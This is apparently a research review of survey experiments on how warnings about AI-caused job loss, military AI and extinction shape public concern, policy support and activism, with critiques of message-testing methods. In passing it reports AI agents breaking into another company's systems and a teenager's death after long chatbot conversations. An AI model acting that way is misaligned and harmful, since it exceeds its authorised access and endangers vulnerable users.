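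Asking people how many jobs they expect AI to destroy, and how soon, would help separate the two explanations. People who are already certain that AI will destroy jobs can't become more certain, but they can still come to expect larger or earlier losses. If a message has that effect, the original question failed to capture it. If it doesn't, people have probably heard the message before, and campaigners need to tell them something new.

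### Bringing the threat to the reader's own job

General warnings fail to make people fear for their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues asked respondents for the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that they would lose their job to automation or AI within five years. None of the statements significantly changed the answers, and the people who read them seemed, if anything, slightly more optimistic about their own future. This cannot be because people's estimates were already too high to rise, since most people answer such questions with a number far below 100. When Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked American workers a similar question about the next ten years, the average answer was 35 percent. People can apparently accept that AI will destroy many jobs without concluding that theirs will be one of them.

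Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 in the spring of 2022. They first asked each person how likely they were to lose their job to automation. Half then saw their own answer next to the average answer that workers in similar jobs had given in an earlier survey. This was bad news for people whose estimate was below the average and good news for those whose estimate was above it.

Among workers who learned of a risk 50 to 100 percentage points higher than their own estimate, the preferred average income tax rate rose by 4 points, and the basic income they thought everyone should receive more than doubled. People who learned that their risk was higher than they had estimated also said they were more likely to join a union, though not to retrain or change occupation. Golin and Rauh told some participants that the risk figure came from a study by Oxford economists and told others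 that it came from people like them, but the source made little difference.

The 4-point increase is much smaller than a simple poll would suggest. In the control group, workers with no fear of losing their job to automation wanted an average tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain of losing it wanted about a third. If fear alone produced this gap of 18 points or more, raising someone's estimate of that risk by 50 to 100 points should have added at least 9 points to their preferred rate. Some participants may not have fully believed the new number, which would explain part of the shortfall. But workers who fear automation probably also differ from the rest in income, age and outlook, and would want higher taxes anyway.

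Another way to make the threat feel real is to let people use the technology. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks. Participants had to improve a rude and badly spelled email, judge two opposing essays on a universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to. They had predicted that the users would become more afraid of losing their jobs.

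Asking people to use ChatGPT did not noticeably raise their fear of being replaced at work. In the control group, 19 percent thought it likely that AI or other technology would replace them within five years, and the share was 2.7 points lower among those asked to use ChatGPT. The 95 percent interval runs from about −7 to +2 points, which is good evidence against any sizeable rise in fear. Those asked to use ChatGPT were also more favourable to AI in general. The share who agreed that it "poses a serious threat to humanity" was 10 points below the control group's 49 percent, and the share who wanted the government to limit some forms of AI was 8 points below the control group's 67 percent.

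Trying AI may not always reassure people. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account. Only about one in six of the people YouGov approached had one, so the sample may have been more open to the technology than most people. The tasks also made AI look like a helpful assistant. The systems of 2023 were much weaker than today's, and someone who watches a current one do a week of her work in an afternoon might react quite differently.

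What people see AI do may matter too. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI. Reactions could have differed between the two studies because Haslberger's participants experienced AI as helpful, whereas these workers watched it do their job. But the studies also differed in date, sample and questions, so testing this explanation would require a direct comparison.

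### What worried people want done

In experiments, people often accept a warning about jobs without changing their views on policy. The results therefore only partly support the view, held by some campaigners for everyday-harm messages, that fear of unemployment will create demand for strict rules on AI.

The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarises three experiments by Baobao Zhang, who found that greater awareness of automation at work did not make people more supportive of policies to prepare workers for it, or less opposed to globalisation. Workers who blamed foreigners for lost jobs remained just as hostile to immigration and trade after learning that machines are the bigger threat, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Haslberger and colleagues report that the information did change what people believed about the risk of automation.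 Menon and Zhang likewise found more concern but no more support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

The workers in Golin and Rauh's study did want more redistribution, perhaps because each had received a number about their own occupation. But Zhang also tried job-specific information, without success, so making the message personal may not be enough.

Other results suggest that fear for jobs leads people to favour slowing the technology rather than compensating workers. Haslberger and colleagues cite a Spanish experiment by Gallego and others, in which information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. Anelli's videos affected views on regulation but not on traditional redistribution. Battiston's readers supported taxing robots significantly more after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic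 one. Support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so the increase can't be attributed to the warning.

Someone campaigning for limits on the most advanced AI systems should ask about those limits specifically, because a person who wants to stop her employer from replacing its call centre with AI could also say yes to "Do you want the government to act on AI?"

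People may also support a policy without fearing for themselves. In a study by Haslberger and colleagues, participants asked to use ChatGPT felt no more at risk, but their support for government-provided training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that these people expected to do well but worried about others, an explanation they proposed after seeing the results. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have influenced participants' views on welfare while helping them with one of the tasks, which was to assess arguments about a universal basic income.

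### Three different warnings about war

A survey item about "AI in warfare" may refer to quite different dangers.

| Warning | What goes wrong | What a worried person might support |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A machine selects and kills people without a human decision | A ban, or a rule that a human must decide |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Someone uses AI to help build, say, a biological weapon | Restrictions on who can use powerful AI, and for what |
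| Escalation between states | AI speeds up a crisis or an arms race until leaders lose control | An agreement with rival states, or a faster national programme |

If a researcher puts all three into one text and concern rises, she can't tell which one raised it or what her readers now want. For example, someone horrified by a terrorist with a biological weapon may be happy for his own army to have autonomous drones.

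People also already see some dangers as more likely or more severe than others. In an older American survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, respondents rated 15 global risks. On average, they put the likelihood of conflict between major countries at 60 percent, of a disaster involving weapons of mass destruction at 49 percent, and of harmful consequences of AI at 45 percent. They gave weapons of mass destruction the highest impact of the 15 risks and AI the second lowest. A campaigner who warns that AI could help someone build such a weapon therefore doesn't need to explain why that would be terrible, but people may doubt that AI would make much difference.

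A campaigner who raises autonomous weapons draws on a moral objection that many people already share. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan, in January 2026. They asked how appropriate it was for the military to use AI in six ways, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country, but its average support fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

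### More worried and more supportive

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted before collecting their data. Among respondents who were alike on the other things the survey measured, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, with both measured on seven-point scales.

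This is only a weak correlation. A four-point difference in how risky people thought AI was typically went with a difference of only 0.4 points in support, compared with 1.8 points for the same difference in perceived benefits. Respondents read no messages, so the survey can't show that warning people about AI makes them want more of it in the armed forces. Golin and Rauh's tax figures show how much such a correlation can differ from the effect of changing someone's mind.

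The risk questions covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, voter manipulation and existential threats to humanity, but not war. If perceived risk did cause support for military AI, that would be a problem for people who warn about jobs or extinction as much as for those who warn about weapons.

Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel threatened, so they take similar steps. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want their country to be without it if they expect rivals to have it. The other is that people who see great risks in AI may simply expect it to have large effects, both good and bad.

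In the same survey, people with more confidence in international rules were keener on military AI, which counts against the security dilemma as an explanation. If fear of a lawless world drove support, people with less confidence should have been keener, as the researchers had also predicted. But in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive. This fits the idea that people want military AI because of a threatening neighbour, though Jungherr and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

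Another possible explanation is that some people give high numbers to almost everything. That would fit the finding that support for military AI rose with perceived benefits, perceived risks and confidence in international rules. Even people with stronger moral opposition to autonomous weapons were very slightly more supportive of the nonlethal uses of AI. But this habit can't explain all the results, because they were also clearly less supportive of the system that kills without human intervention.

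People who considered AI risky were again more supportive of that system, and the link was somewhat stronger than for military AI as a whole. Fearing AI in general evidently doesn't mean opposing autonomous weapons. A campaigner for a ban on these weapons would do better to test a message about machines making life-and-death decisions than one about how dangerous AI is.

She also needs to know why her readers object. Jungherr and colleagues cite research by Horowitz and Maxey (2026), who distinguish people who reject autonomous weapons on principle from people whose opposition depends on how well the weapons work. A warning that these weapons make mistakes may persuade the second group, but the manufacturer can regain their support by announcing that the new model makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

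### How a rival can reverse the effect

Earlier research by Horowitz, DiGiuseppe and others, which Jungherr and colleagues also cite, links a greater sense of threat to more support for military innovation. A simple model shows how a warning about AI and war could have this effect on someone who would much rather avoid an arms race. Suppose she values the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
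|---|---|---|
| Her country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Her country builds | 2 | 1 |

She likes mutual restraint best, and fears most that her country will hold back while the rival builds. If she puts the probability that the rival builds at p, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) to her on average, and building is worth 2(1 − p) + p. Building is the better choice when

2 − p > 3 − 3p, that is, when p > 1/2.

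Suppose she starts with p at 0.4, so she wants her country to hold back. She then reads that the rival is racing ahead with military AI, and p rises to 0.6. Now she wants her country to build, although mutual restraint is still her first choice.

Other sentences about the same danger change the values in the table instead. If she reads that an arms race could end in an accidental war, the value she gives to both sides building may fall from 1 to 0.5. She then prefers building only when p is above 2/3, so even at 0.6 she favours restraint. If she reads that a country without military AI would be defenceless, the value of the worst outcome may fall from 0 to −1, and she prefers building once p is above 1/3. All three sentences could appear in one paragraph about AI and war, and each could make her more concerned.

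The numbers are invented, and few people form opinions by calculation. But a question about concern alone would not distinguish these three reactions. Asking only whether her country should develop military AI would not be enough either, because at 0.6 she would say yes and still welcome a treaty that bound both sides. A researcher testing a warfare message should therefore ask separately about concern, building military AI, an agreement that also binds rivals, and holding back even if rivals don't.

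To test the effect of mentioning a rival, a researcher could give 1,000 people a text about AI escalating a crisis and another 1,000 the same text with an added sentence about a rival's progress. With groups of that size, she could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points in support for building. She could also have a third group of 1,000 read an unrelated text, to see whether either version raised concern.

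## Which frame wins when several are tested together

The studies so far looked at extinction, job loss and warfare separately, with different samples and questions, so a campaigner can't compare their results to decide which danger to talk about. Two recent tests, one in the United States and one in Britain, put several frames to the same people, and extinction came last in both. But both tests were designed to find the message most likely to make people act, and a message that is less effective at that can still make people more worried.

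### The American test

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act on AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They recruited people through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

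The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People tended to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk did worst. The three messages about children scored more alike than those on any other theme, so that theme's success didn't depend on one good message.

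One weak message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," greatly lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the average would have been about zero, the midpoint of the scale. Each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what someone could say about a subject, which is a reason for caution about all the themes in the test. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme mattered more than the tactic, because jobs and children beat the other themes whichever tactic the message used. That may be right, but the three messages on existential risk could still have been weak examples.

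The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The detailed results are less uniform:

| Group | How it differed |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Placed existential risk fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Responded most strongly to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over, with adult children | Showed the strongest response to children and jobs |
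| Women | Favoured messages about children more than men did |
| People without children | Placed children second |
| Trump voters and the oldest respondents | Were the main audience for weapons of mass destruction |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. It came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, but that is weak evidence that extinction works better on the young. If the sample matched the American population, it included only about 120 people that age, and rankings in a group that small can shift by chance.

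### How MaxDiff produces a score

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as the most compelling, subtract how often they picked it as the least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose ten people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
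|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 1 | (4 − 1) / 10 = +0.3 |
| Children | 3 | 2 | (3 − 2) / 10 = +0.1 |
| Weapons | 2 | 2 | (2 − 2) / 10 = 0 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4 |

In the real test, each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats (15 × 4). Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person and roughly 3,500 times across the sample, which is plenty for ranking them.

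The four scores in the table always add up to zero, because every question adds one "most" and one "least". A score of zero therefore means that a message did about as well as the average message in the test, not that it had no effect on anyone. Similarly, a score below zero doesn't mean that a message backfired.

Researchers often fit a statistical model instead of counting, but the model has the same limit. It gives each message i an appeal, uᵢ, and assumes that the probability of someone picking it from a set of four is

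e^uᵢ / (e^u₁ + e^u₂ + e^u₃ + e^u₄).

If the jobs message has an appeal of 1 and the other three have 0, people pick jobs 2.72 / 5.72, or about 48 percent, of the time. Adding 5 to the appeal of all four messages multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels out, so people still pick jobs 48 percent of the time. Their choices therefore can't show whether the four messages are all strong or all weak.

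MaxDiff has no control group, so it ranks messages without measuring how much each one raises concern. One of the 18 messages would have come first even if none had any effect. If the jobs message raised concern by 0.5 points and the extinction message by 0.4, extinction could come last even though it worked nearly as well.

The ranking also depends on which messages are tested. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment, the theme that later ranked first in the British test, so jobs may have come first in their test partly because that theme was missing.

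An average score also doesn't show how many people strongly favor a message. A message scores zero if 30 percent of people pick it as the most compelling and 30 percent as the least compelling, but also if nobody picks it either way. Both messages may work equally well for a campaigner who wants a million signatures, but one who wants 300 people to give up their weekends should prefer the message that divides people. The two remaining messages on mental health seem to have divided people in this way, since they were chosen as most and least compelling about equally often.

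### Compelling and persuasive

Campaigners want to know how a message affects people, but people asked to pick the most compelling message are not very good at judging that. For *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe collected studies that had compared pairs of messages both by asking people which was more persuasive and by measuring which actually persuaded more. The two methods agreed on a little under six pairs in ten, where chance would give five. Consistent with this, readers found AI Impacts' text about music compelling, but it hardly changed their estimates of the risk.

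People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, whereas MaxDiff makes them choose between messages. That may make it a somewhat better guide than the usual ratings, but it still relies on people's judgements.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce the most action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A participant with these views could pick the jobs message every time it appeared without ever writing to a representative about it.

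### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction message's poor results to three tendencies they had predicted before the test. The first, avoiding thoughts of death, comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by pushing the subject away and holding on more tightly to what they already believe. If so, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention because it reminds them of death, and they would dismiss it for the same reason.

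The second concerns growth. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every year. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 in the first year, and expects it to keep rising by 1 a year, will predict 11 after ten years, when the right answer is 1,024. A story in which AI goes from a helpful assistant to a danger to humanity in a few years sounds absurd to her, even if she follows every step.

The third is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind. A parent who reads about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot can easily imagine it. The only examples of an AI takeover come from films, which may make the idea seem less serious.

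The argument is strongest when the three tendencies work together. Readers who would rather not think about dying need only a plausible excuse to stop, and the other two tendencies each provide one: the AI they use is nowhere near that dangerous, and nothing like this has ever happened. The argument also explains why people in AI safety keep choosing a message that the public doesn't take up. The message worked on them, but Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that they are unusual in being able to think about mortal danger and still act. If so, their own reaction is a poor guide to other people's.

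Internet search data fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak when CAIS published its statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. But the difference may reflect the size of the news story more than the frame, since one event was a widely reported death and the other a one-sentence statement. Trippenbach and colleagues call search data an illustrative but limited measure.

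### What the test measured and what it assumed

The test measured which messages people chose, but not how anxious they felt about death, how they expected AI to grow, or whether they could relate a message to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people think about AI.

Their results count somewhat against the argument from mortality, that reminders of death make people turn away. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, ahead of inequality, which is not about death, and people in the focus groups kept returning to stories of children's suicides. If the argument were right, both themes should have done badly too. The arguments from growth and experience fit these results better, because people don't need to understand exponential growth to fear a nuclear or biological weapon, and they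 know what a bombed city looks like.

A more ordinary explanation is that many people don't think extinction is likely, as surveys cited by Trippenbach and colleagues found. Rethink Priorities also found plenty of people who thought the danger was distant or less pressing than other dangers. Someone who thinks AI will probably take her brother's job but probably won't kill everyone has good reason to find the jobs message more compelling, whatever her feelings about death.

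The particular argument may matter too. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), researchers first told people to worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. If conservatives were unconvinced because of who was quoted, that partly explains the extinction message's low average.

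A researcher could separate the three tendencies by testing eight versions of an extinction text, covering every combination of three features: an explicit mention of death, an explanation of doubling, and an example from everyday life. If she gave each version to 250 people, she could compare the 1,000 who read about doubling with the 1,000 who didn't, and use the same 2,000 people to test the other two features. That would be enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations from each feature. A campaigner who wants to talk about extinction would learn much more from this than from another ranking, because she would find out what to change in her message.

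### Can extinction mobilise anyone?

Extinction ranked low in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. They think much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the idea, and that a popular movement about catastrophic risk could be counterproductive. Those claims are much stronger than a low ranking can support.

Wilson cites the movements against nuclear weapons as counterevidence. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the American Nuclear Freeze movement turned an abstract fear into a public cause, and he credits them with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Trippenbach and colleagues would reply, as they did about *The Day After*, that many people then remembered the Second World War. If so, the public can engage with extinction but needs something to connect it to, which events can provide.

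The events of 2026 may have started to do so. Pause AI, a group of campaigns in 17 countries that want to halt development of the most powerful systems, used to sign up about 50 volunteers a week. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that this rose to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and to 681 in the week when the Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.

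The volunteer numbers show that some people act when they hear about extinction, and that the number who do can change quickly. They don't test a frame, because Pause AI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week, and no one can say how many volunteers came in response to the warning, the protests or the break-in. The numbers are also tiny compared with the population of 17 countries. Both message tests took place before these events.

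### From everyday harms to strict rules

If jobs and children mobilise the public but extinction doesn't, a campaigner who cares about extinction has to explain how a movement about chatbots and children would help prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues call their answer "policy demand".

The argument is that campaigns about everyday harms make AI a more important issue to voters. Politicians then hear from parents, workers and many others at once, which gives them a reason to act against the technology industry's wishes. Some measures they could take, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for damage and whistleblower protection, would also apply to extreme risks. Even a narrow first law would create inspectors and procedures that later laws could build on. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries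 about air quality, biodiversity and energy security.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of pressure over child safety after the death of Molly Russell, a teenager to whom Instagram's algorithm had pushed harmful content. Parliament rejected a repeal, ministers have kept adding to the Act, and the government has extended it to AI chatbots. But the essay's author, a technology founder, calls the overlap with rules for the most advanced AI systems his least proven claim. Regulating what chatbots say to children is still far from stopping a company from training a dangerous system.

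Trippenbach and colleagues warn that politicians may stop at parental controls or age limits, which would calm the public without creating wider oversight, and that the industry may dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. They therefore want campaigners to link each everyday harm to structural rules from the start.

The message test has no bearing on this because it included no question about what people wanted the government to do. Engagious provides a little evidence from its first round of research, in which people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, including tighter export controls on AI chips and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince people of the risk of extinction before they will back strict measures. But if people already support these measures, that support can't be credited to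 everyday-harm messages either. Such messages would have to make people push harder for the measures, and support in a focus group doesn't show how hard someone will push.

A direct test would give one group a message about jobs, another a message about extinction, and a control group neither. Each person would then divide 100 points among retraining, age limits for chatbots, safety testing before release, and limits on the most powerful systems. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, people who read the jobs message should give more points than the control group to safety testing and limits on the most powerful systems, not only to retraining.

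The choice of everyday harm would also matter. Trippenbach and colleagues think two groups of the public are the easiest to mobilise. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are well educated, use AI eagerly and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians", the larger group, are older and more affluent, don't feel their own jobs are especially at risk, and worry more about the wider world, including AI in warfare. The message that won the test may not be the best one for them.

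### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, applied for funding on Manifund for experiments that would measure action more directly. It proposed experiments in the United States and Britain with eight conditions each, covering harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The lab planned to measure what people said they would do and real actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, but did not list general concern or voting intention as outcomes.

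The trial that followed was larger and covered more harms. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults took part, and the lab tested 11 arguments. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives four of the scores on an index of willingness to act:

| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The lab confirms this order in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* and adds that job losses are the harm people mention most often unprompted. The lab also tested algorithmic bias and surveillance. Its original plan included warfare, but it published no score for that frame.

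The extinction message has now come last in two countries and with two different methods. That is fair evidence that an extinction message alone is unlikely to do much to get a broad public to act, or at least that it was unlikely to in early 2026.

The index makes it hard to tell how much worse extinction did. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the results to the best argument. If environmental harm raised willingness to act by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale and extinction raised it by 0.1, extinction would score 14. It would also score 14 if the effects were 0.07 and 0.01, a difference too small to matter to campaigners. If zero stands for people who read nothing, extinction made readers slightly more willing to act, but if it stands for something else, extinction could have made them less willing.

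More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, but this total doesn't show which argument led people to sign. If participants were split equally into 11 groups, each group had about 315 people. With groups that size, the trial could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the shares who signed differed by at least about 10 percentage points.

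Anger was the emotion most closely linked to willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety, but this doesn't show that campaigners could make people more willing to act by making them angry. The lab randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, and people who were already keen to fight the AI companies would probably report more anger after reading almost anything.

Environmental harm may also have won because it gives people something specific they can do. The lab points out that a data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and people can object to each of them. In a Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Readers can picture themselves stopping a building much more easily than stopping superintelligence, and they might be more willing to act on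 extinction if the message gave them an equally clear target.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the same pattern outside the survey. Pause AI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But the two numbers aren't comparable, because marching takes an afternoon and signing a petition takes a minute. And although the residents got what they wanted, the company could build the data centre somewhere else and train the same system there.

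### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people in one sample to warnings about warfare, job loss or extinction and then measured both general concern and voting intention. Hoes and Gilardi compared catastrophic risks with immediate harms, but they didn't test warfare as a separate frame or ask about votes. Social Change Lab's published results are about action. A new study would therefore be needed to show which of the three frames does most to raise general concern or improve a candidate's chances.

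There is not yet a controlled experiment that shows which frame wins, and the rankings can't replace one. Even if the rankings were perfect, they could disagree with an experiment without either being wrong.

Far more Americans already believe that AI endangers jobs than that it could cause human extinction. If people find messages they already believe more compelling, the jobs message would easily win a MaxDiff. But extinction has more doubters, so if each message won over the same share of its doubters, the extinction message would change more minds and win the experiment. Both results would be correct, because a MaxDiff measures which message people prefer.

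It also matters whether people see messages together or alone. In a MaxDiff, someone might see extinction next to a message about a child who confides in a chatbot, and extinction may look remote by comparison. In an experiment, people read one message on its own, which is closer to how they would come across a leaflet. Neither method includes the conversations people ordinarily have about what they read. The FrameWorks Institute tried to allow for this by retesting frames that had done well in its surveys, using six group discussions with 36 people.

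Even in controlled experiments, which frame wins can depend on what the researchers measure. Sinclair et al. (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Interventions that stressed the social relevance of climate change were the most effective at getting people to share articles and petitions, while those that made people think about the future did most to motivate a broad range of actions, from driving less to donating and volunteering.

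MaxDiff is still useful for narrowing a long list of drafts. It works best within a single theme, for example to choose the best of ten messages about extinction, because people's prior belief in the danger affects all those drafts in much the same way. The campaigner can then test her best message on each of the three dangers against a control group. To detect a 3-point change in votes, she would need about 4,400 people in each of the four groups, or 17,600 in all. At the price Wilson paid per respondent, that would cost about $28,000, roughly twice what Social Change Lab had budgeted for recruitment.

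## Telling the same risk in different ways

A campaigner can present the same extinction risk in different ways. She can describe one person or give the number at risk, frighten her readers or give them hope, quote a scientist or a chief executive, and compare AI with nuclear war or leave the comparison out. Researchers have rarely tested these choices on extinction, so much of the evidence comes from studies of other AI risks, climate change and satellites.

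### One victim or many

Tabi Ward's team compared stories about one victim with statistics for AI risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one version and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that concern rose whichever version people read, but the difference between the two groups is better evidence than the rise. People who read about a single victim ended up 0.06 points more concerned than those who read statistics (p = 0.016). That is the difference you would get if one in 17 readers of the single-victim version moved up by one extra point. With about 900 people in each group, a difference with that p-value is at most about 0.11 standard deviations, whatever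 scale the researchers used.

Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. Ward's team ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and attributed 0.04 of the 0.06 points to vividness. The remaining 0.02 could easily be chance. Another possible explanation, whether the risk felt controllable, accounted for almost none of the effect. The analysis supports vividness as the explanation but can't prove it, because the researchers controlled which story people read, not how vivid they found it. Someone who found a story worrying for another reason might also have called it vivid.

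Two small experiments on ocean acidification, another danger few people have seen for themselves, support the same conclusion. A vivid message raised worry in both Norway and Britain, but plain facts had no clear effect in Norway and mixed effects in Britain.

The evidence for the advantage of a single victim is weaker. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* reports a repeat of Kogut and Ritov's well-known experiment on people's willingness to help. In the original, identifying the victims mattered more when there was one victim than when there was a group. This pattern accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in people's answers in the original and none in the repeat.

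Applying Ward's result to extinction is an inference. Most of her team's stories were about harm to real people, whereas extinction has no victims yet and would make everyone a victim if it happened. It is somewhat encouraging that participants found the one hypothetical story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, the most compelling, but what people find compelling is a poor guide to what persuades them.

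A reader who commented on the write-up doubted that the advice carries over to extinction, because a vivid account has to be specific and specific accounts seem to backfire. There is a good reason to worry about this. If a story of an AI takeover has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of only

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent.

A reader who finds one step in a scenario silly may also dismiss its conclusion, even though extinction could happen in other ways. A campaigner could avoid this by describing one moment in detail and leaving open how it came about. No one seems to have tested whether that works.

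### Bringing the risk close

A more ambitious approach makes the reader the victim of the story's events. In both experiments in *The As-If Machine*, people filled in a form about their own lives and then wrote a story about themselves, while an AI system suggested how to continue it. In the first experiment, they spent about six minutes describing a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to training grants. In the second, they described living through a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read an expert-written story about the same subject.

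| Subject | Sense that the risk was close | Support for policies to address it |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | +0.36 standard deviations | +0.16 |
| Satellite security | +0.38 | +0.54 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy views more than three times as much for satellites. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites because science funding divides people more. They had also changed the policy questions after the first experiment, partly to leave more room for answers to rise, and this may explain some of the gap.

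Support for science funding rose by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about it, and hardly changed among better-informed people. In both experiments, the personal stories mainly affected people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had little to do with them. Many people feel that way about extinction from AI, so a similar exercise might work on them, but neither experiment was about AI risk. People with unfavourable views of AI also felt closer to the risk after writing with the system, so a campaign against dangerous AI could use such a tool without necessarily losing that audience.

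A leaflet can describe a place its readers know, such as a hospital or a school, but its writer can't interview them, so the personalisation is much weaker than in either experiment.

### Fear, hope and a believable remedy

The Oxford master's dissertation on existential risk messages is the most direct test of tone. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

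| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three; highest after the hope article |
| Support for a six-month pause in AI development | Highest after the fear article |
| Intention to read or talk more about the risks | Higher than in the control group after both the fear and hope articles |

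Nine percent of people who read the fear article gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If each group had about 300 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for this difference is roughly 3 to 11 percentage points. People who read the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

The three articles produced differences in support for a regulatory agency that were small enough to be chance, so the dissertation doesn't show that hope wins more support than fear. People who felt more fear were more supportive of an agency, and so were those who thought regulation would be effective, a belief that seemed to matter even more than fear. The hope article had a more cheerful tone but also described efforts to reduce the risk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from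 the effect of giving readers a reason to think something could be done.

The study used only one article for each tone, and its author acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Readers also found the fear article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect on perceived risk.

Researchers on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, often recommend offering a remedy. They reason that a frightened person can feel better either by dealing with the danger or by deciding that it isn't real, and that someone who knows of nothing that would help may have only the second option. Maskell (2022) summarises the evidence from several fields as showing that fear appeals work best when they combine a threat with something that gives people a sense of control, and that the sense of control is what leads them to act.

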